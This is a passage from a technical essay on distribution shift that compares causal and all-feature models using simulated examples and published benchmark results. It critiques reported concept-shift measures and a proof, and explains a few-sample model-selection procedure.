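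The order of the two steps affects the answer. If we first change the accuracy in each group and keep the old mix of ages, overall accuracy falls from 84% to 82%, so we attribute 2 points of the loss to concept shift and 12 to covariate shift. A researcher can avoid choosing an order by averaging the two, but should say so. Splitting the loss also requires enough similar cases in both domains. If the old domain had no elderly people, we could not know how accurate the model would have been for them.

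Without age in the data, all 14 points would count as concept shift. A small group of causal features can therefore show more concept shift than the full set, even if every mechanism stayed the same, and comparing total accuracy losses cannot reveal this.

### Hidden causes that change between environments

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) attribute the success of models that use all features to hidden confounding in *When Shift Happens*. If a hidden cause affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution differs between environments, the relation between the recorded causes and the outcome will usually differ too. A model may then do better if it learns what is specific to each environment or includes proxies, which are features that contain information about the hidden cause.

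They illustrate this with simulated data in which Y rises with X within every environment, but falls with X when one pools the data. We can construct a similar case. Let the hidden cause U be the same for everyone in an environment, and let its variance across environments be 4. The equations are

X = U + noise

Y = X − 2U + noise

with noise of variance 1. Within an environment, raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. In the pooled data the slope is −0.6, because environments with a high X also have a high U.

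X averages 10 in two new environments. In the first, U is 10. In the second, U is zero and an outside intervention has raised X by 10. The table compares the average predictions of four models with the true average of Y. The last model uses a proxy W, which equals U plus noise of variance 0.25.

| Model | First environment (U = 10) | Second environment (X raised) |
|---|---|---|
| True average of Y | −10 | 10 |
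| Pooled regression on X | −6 | −6 |
| X and the environment's average X | −10 | −10 |
| Causal effect of X only | 10 | 10 |
| X and the proxy W | −9.0 | 6.2 |

Adding the environment's average X, one of the remedies Reddy and colleagues demonstrate, is exactly right in the first environment, where the causal coefficient is off by 20. In the second environment, the results are reversed. X has the same distribution in both, so we couldn't choose between the models using unlabeled data on X, however much we had. We can choose using the proxy W, which averages 10 in one environment and zero in the other.

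This may explain why non-causal features helped in the sixteen tasks. Nobody recorded every influence on a person's income or health, but many of the recorded features are related to the missing influences. The proxy only works if its relation to U stays the same, so the last model would also fail if W were measured differently in the new environment.

### Accuracy by feature group

Reddy and colleagues also trained five methods on tabular data sets from the same benchmark, using Nastl and Hardt's groups. They report these average accuracies:

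| Method | Training environments: causal | Arguably causal | All | New environments: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 81.2% | 84.8% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Ordinary neural network | 80.5% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 80.9% | 83.8% | 78.4% | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 67.9% | 68.2% | 71.2% | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
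| VREx | 54.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The first two methods use ordinary training. Group DRO minimizes the error in the worst training group, and VREx penalizes differences in error between environments.

Most of the gain in new environments comes from adding the arguably causal features. Adding the remaining features changes accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.9 points, and three of the five methods do slightly better without them. These are averages over five random choices of settings, so they are a weaker test than Nastl and Hardt's tuned models. But they suggest that including all the possible causes matters more than including every feature.

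The gap between ordinary training and the invariance methods may reflect failed training. In a separate comparison with tuned settings, invariant risk minimization scored 80.91% on food stamps in the training environments and 78.01% in the new one, with a standard deviation of zero over five runs. Its standard deviation was also zero on income and unemployment. The networks had probably learned to predict one label for everybody, in which case their low scores are not evidence about invariance.

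### Testing the explanation

Reddy and colleagues' main evidence for hidden confounding in the real data is that four distributions differ between environments: the features, the label, the features given the label, and the label given the features. A shift in a hidden confounder can change all four at once, but so can a change in how the outcome is generated combined with an ordinary change in the features.

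Food stamps are a good example, since states have their own eligibility rules. Suppose 30% of households in one state have low incomes and 30% have middle incomes, and only those with low incomes receive food stamps. In another state the shares are 20% and 40%, and both groups receive them. The share of households receiving food stamps rises from 30% to 60%, and middle-income households go from none of the recipients to two thirds of them. The distributions of income and food stamp receipt both change, as does the distribution of each given the other. Within each state, however, income determines who receives food stamps, so there is no hidden confounder. Proxies for other household characteristics would not help, because the model lacks the state's rule.

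Reddy and colleagues also asked a language model, GPT-4o, to list possible hidden confounders for several of the data sets. Its suggestions, such as state economic policy, were plausible, but they are not evidence that any of these factors caused the shifts.

The measured amounts of concept shift cannot be right. Reddy and colleagues measure it by how much information the environment adds about the label once the features are known. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit of information, so the value cannot exceed 1, or 0.69 with natural logarithms. Seven of the eight reported values lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The preprint's appendix gives the same one-bit maximum for another measure of information about a yes-or-no label.

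The other columns of the same table provide a second check. Whatever the distribution, the four measures must satisfy

concept shift = label shift + shift in features given the label − covariate shift

If the other three values were exact, concept shift would have to be much smaller:

| Data set | Reported concept shift | Implied by the other three values |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 2.03 | 0.08 |
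| Food stamps | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public health coverage | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | 2.13 | 0.06 |
| Hypertension | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The estimator is probably the cause. The preprint's toolbox estimates information from the distances between neighboring data points, a method meant for continuous variables. Labels, environments and many survey answers are categories, so many data points coincide exactly. The other three columns come from the same toolbox, so the implied values are also rough.

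Reddy and colleagues report that all the values differ significantly from zero, but their test accounts only for variation between random subsets of the data. An estimator that is wrong by the same amount every time would pass it. The slides for the 2026 conference version, *When Shifts Happen* by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, repeat the accuracies but omit the concept-shift values. The abstract of the accepted paper, *When Shift Happens*, still attributes the success of using all features to hidden confounding.

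The theoretical argument has a gap too. Reddy and colleagues state that, when a hidden cause affects both the features and the label, the features carry as much information about the label in the pooled data as within environments on average. They conclude that good generalization requires learning environment-specific relationships. Their proof combines two inequalities, one for how much information the environment carries about the features and one for how much it carries about the label. By the equation above, the first implies that the features carry at least as much information about the label within environments as in the pooled data, and the second implies that they carry at most as much. The inequalities can both hold only if the two amounts are equal, which the causal graph does not ensure.

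For instance, suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients, but one treats severe cases and the other mild ones. In the severe-case hospital, 90% of patients have a certain symptom and 90% need surgery. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each hospital, the symptom and the need for surgery are independent, so the symptom gives no information about who needs surgery. In the pooled data, it gives 0.32 bits. The theorem also requires an effect between the symptom and surgery, but a very weak effect would hardly change these numbers. The slides still present the result as a theorem.

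None of this rules out hidden confounding, which is likely in almost any survey, but the case for it as the explanation rests on plausibility and the simulated examples. One could test it directly by recording a suspected confounder, such as local living costs, and checking whether the relation between the other features and the outcome then becomes the same in every state.

### When a few labeled samples from the new domain are available

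In the example with U and X, a single labeled observation from the new environment would usually have been enough to choose between the models, because their predictions were 20 units apart. Kostin and colleagues work out how many labeled samples are needed in general. The researcher starts with several sets of features that might be invariant, trains a linear model on each using plentiful data from the old domain, and uses the few labeled samples from the new domain to choose among the models.

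What matters is the margin, the difference in mean squared error between the best candidate and another one in the new domain. With M candidates and n labeled samples, the samples can separate the good candidates from the bad ones if the margins are larger than about

log(M) / n

This leaves out constants that depend on the scale of the data, and it assumes plenty of data from the old domain and a limited change in the features. For two candidates and 50 samples, the threshold is about 0.014. Kostin and colleagues also prove a matching limit for two candidates. If the margin is much smaller than 1/n, no method can reliably benefit from the better candidate, even with unlimited data from the old domain.

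The obvious method is to pick the candidate with the lowest error on the new samples. In general, this can require a margin of the order of the square root of log(M)/n, which is much larger:

| Candidates | Labeled samples | log(M)/n | Square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| 512 | 50 | 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 500 | 0.0014 | 0.04 |
| 512 | 500 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

Kostin and colleagues reach the smaller threshold in two steps:

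1. They split the new samples in half. On the first half, they train a model from scratch and discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from it. If no candidate is left, they use the new model.
2. On the second half, they combine the remaining candidates into a weighted average, discard those that differ too much from the average, and repeat until nothing changes.

The first step ensures that the result is never much worse than if the old domain were ignored. This guarantee holds only when there are somewhat more new samples than features.

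Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidate feature sets. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, and without causal knowledge all of them are candidates. Knowing the graph and which mechanisms have changed can reduce these to one when there is no hidden confounding. With hidden confounding, the number of candidates can still grow exponentially with the number of features.

### How large the shift has to be

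Kostin and colleagues turn their skin cancer example into a set of linear equations. There are two causes and two symptoms, and all noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by t, while the other symptom keeps its mechanism. The mean squared errors of models trained on the old population are:

| Features used | Error | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
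| All | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both causes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One cause | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 11.00 |

The last row shows what can happen when the list of causes is incomplete. If the old data came from two sources that differed only in the first cause, invariant causal prediction would return only that cause. A model that uses only the first cause does worse at every value of t than the model with all features, because the second cause has also shifted.

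The model with both causes beats the one with all features only if t is greater than about 2.4, that is, if the shift is more than twice the standard deviation of the noise. Adding the stable symptom to the causes lowers this threshold to about 1.2. If the shifts in the sixteen tasks were mostly milder than this, the models with all features would have won even if the list of causes was correct and the mechanisms were perfectly stable.

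Near t = 1.2 the margin is almost zero, so a few samples are not enough to tell the two best models apart, but choosing the wrong one does little harm. The margin increases with the square of t, so the choice becomes easy at larger t. In Kostin and colleagues' simulations, four labeled samples were too few to rule out the bad candidates at medium shifts, while eight worked much better. At large shifts, even the procedure that used no causal knowledge found the best invariant model with either four or eight samples.

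The advantage also lasts only until enough labeled samples from the new population are available. With normally distributed noise, an ordinary regression trained on about 16 labeled samples from that population would already reach an error of 0.5 in this example, and its error would approach 0.33 with more samples. Causal knowledge is most useful here when the shift is large and labels are very scarce.

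Kostin and colleagues also tested the procedure on the light tunnel of Gamella and colleagues. The task was to predict the infrared reading after a change to the exposure time of the visible-light reading. The model trained on all features in the old domains had the highest error of the methods compared, followed by anchor regression and invariant causal prediction. The new procedure had a low error with few labeled samples, and with more labeled samples it improved on picking the best candidate. Kostin and colleagues chose the procedure's settings using a rule of thumb that worked well in practice, not the values the theorem requires.

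The second experiment used gene activity in retinal cells, with one of ten genes as the outcome. Invariant causal prediction rejected every set of features, as expected when many unmeasured genes affect the measured ones. Kostin and colleagues therefore gave the procedure all 512 subsets of the other nine genes. With that many candidates, the threshold at 50 samples is nine times as high as with two. The list was made without causal knowledge, so the experiment tests how well the procedure chooses between models but cannot show whether knowing the causes would have helped.
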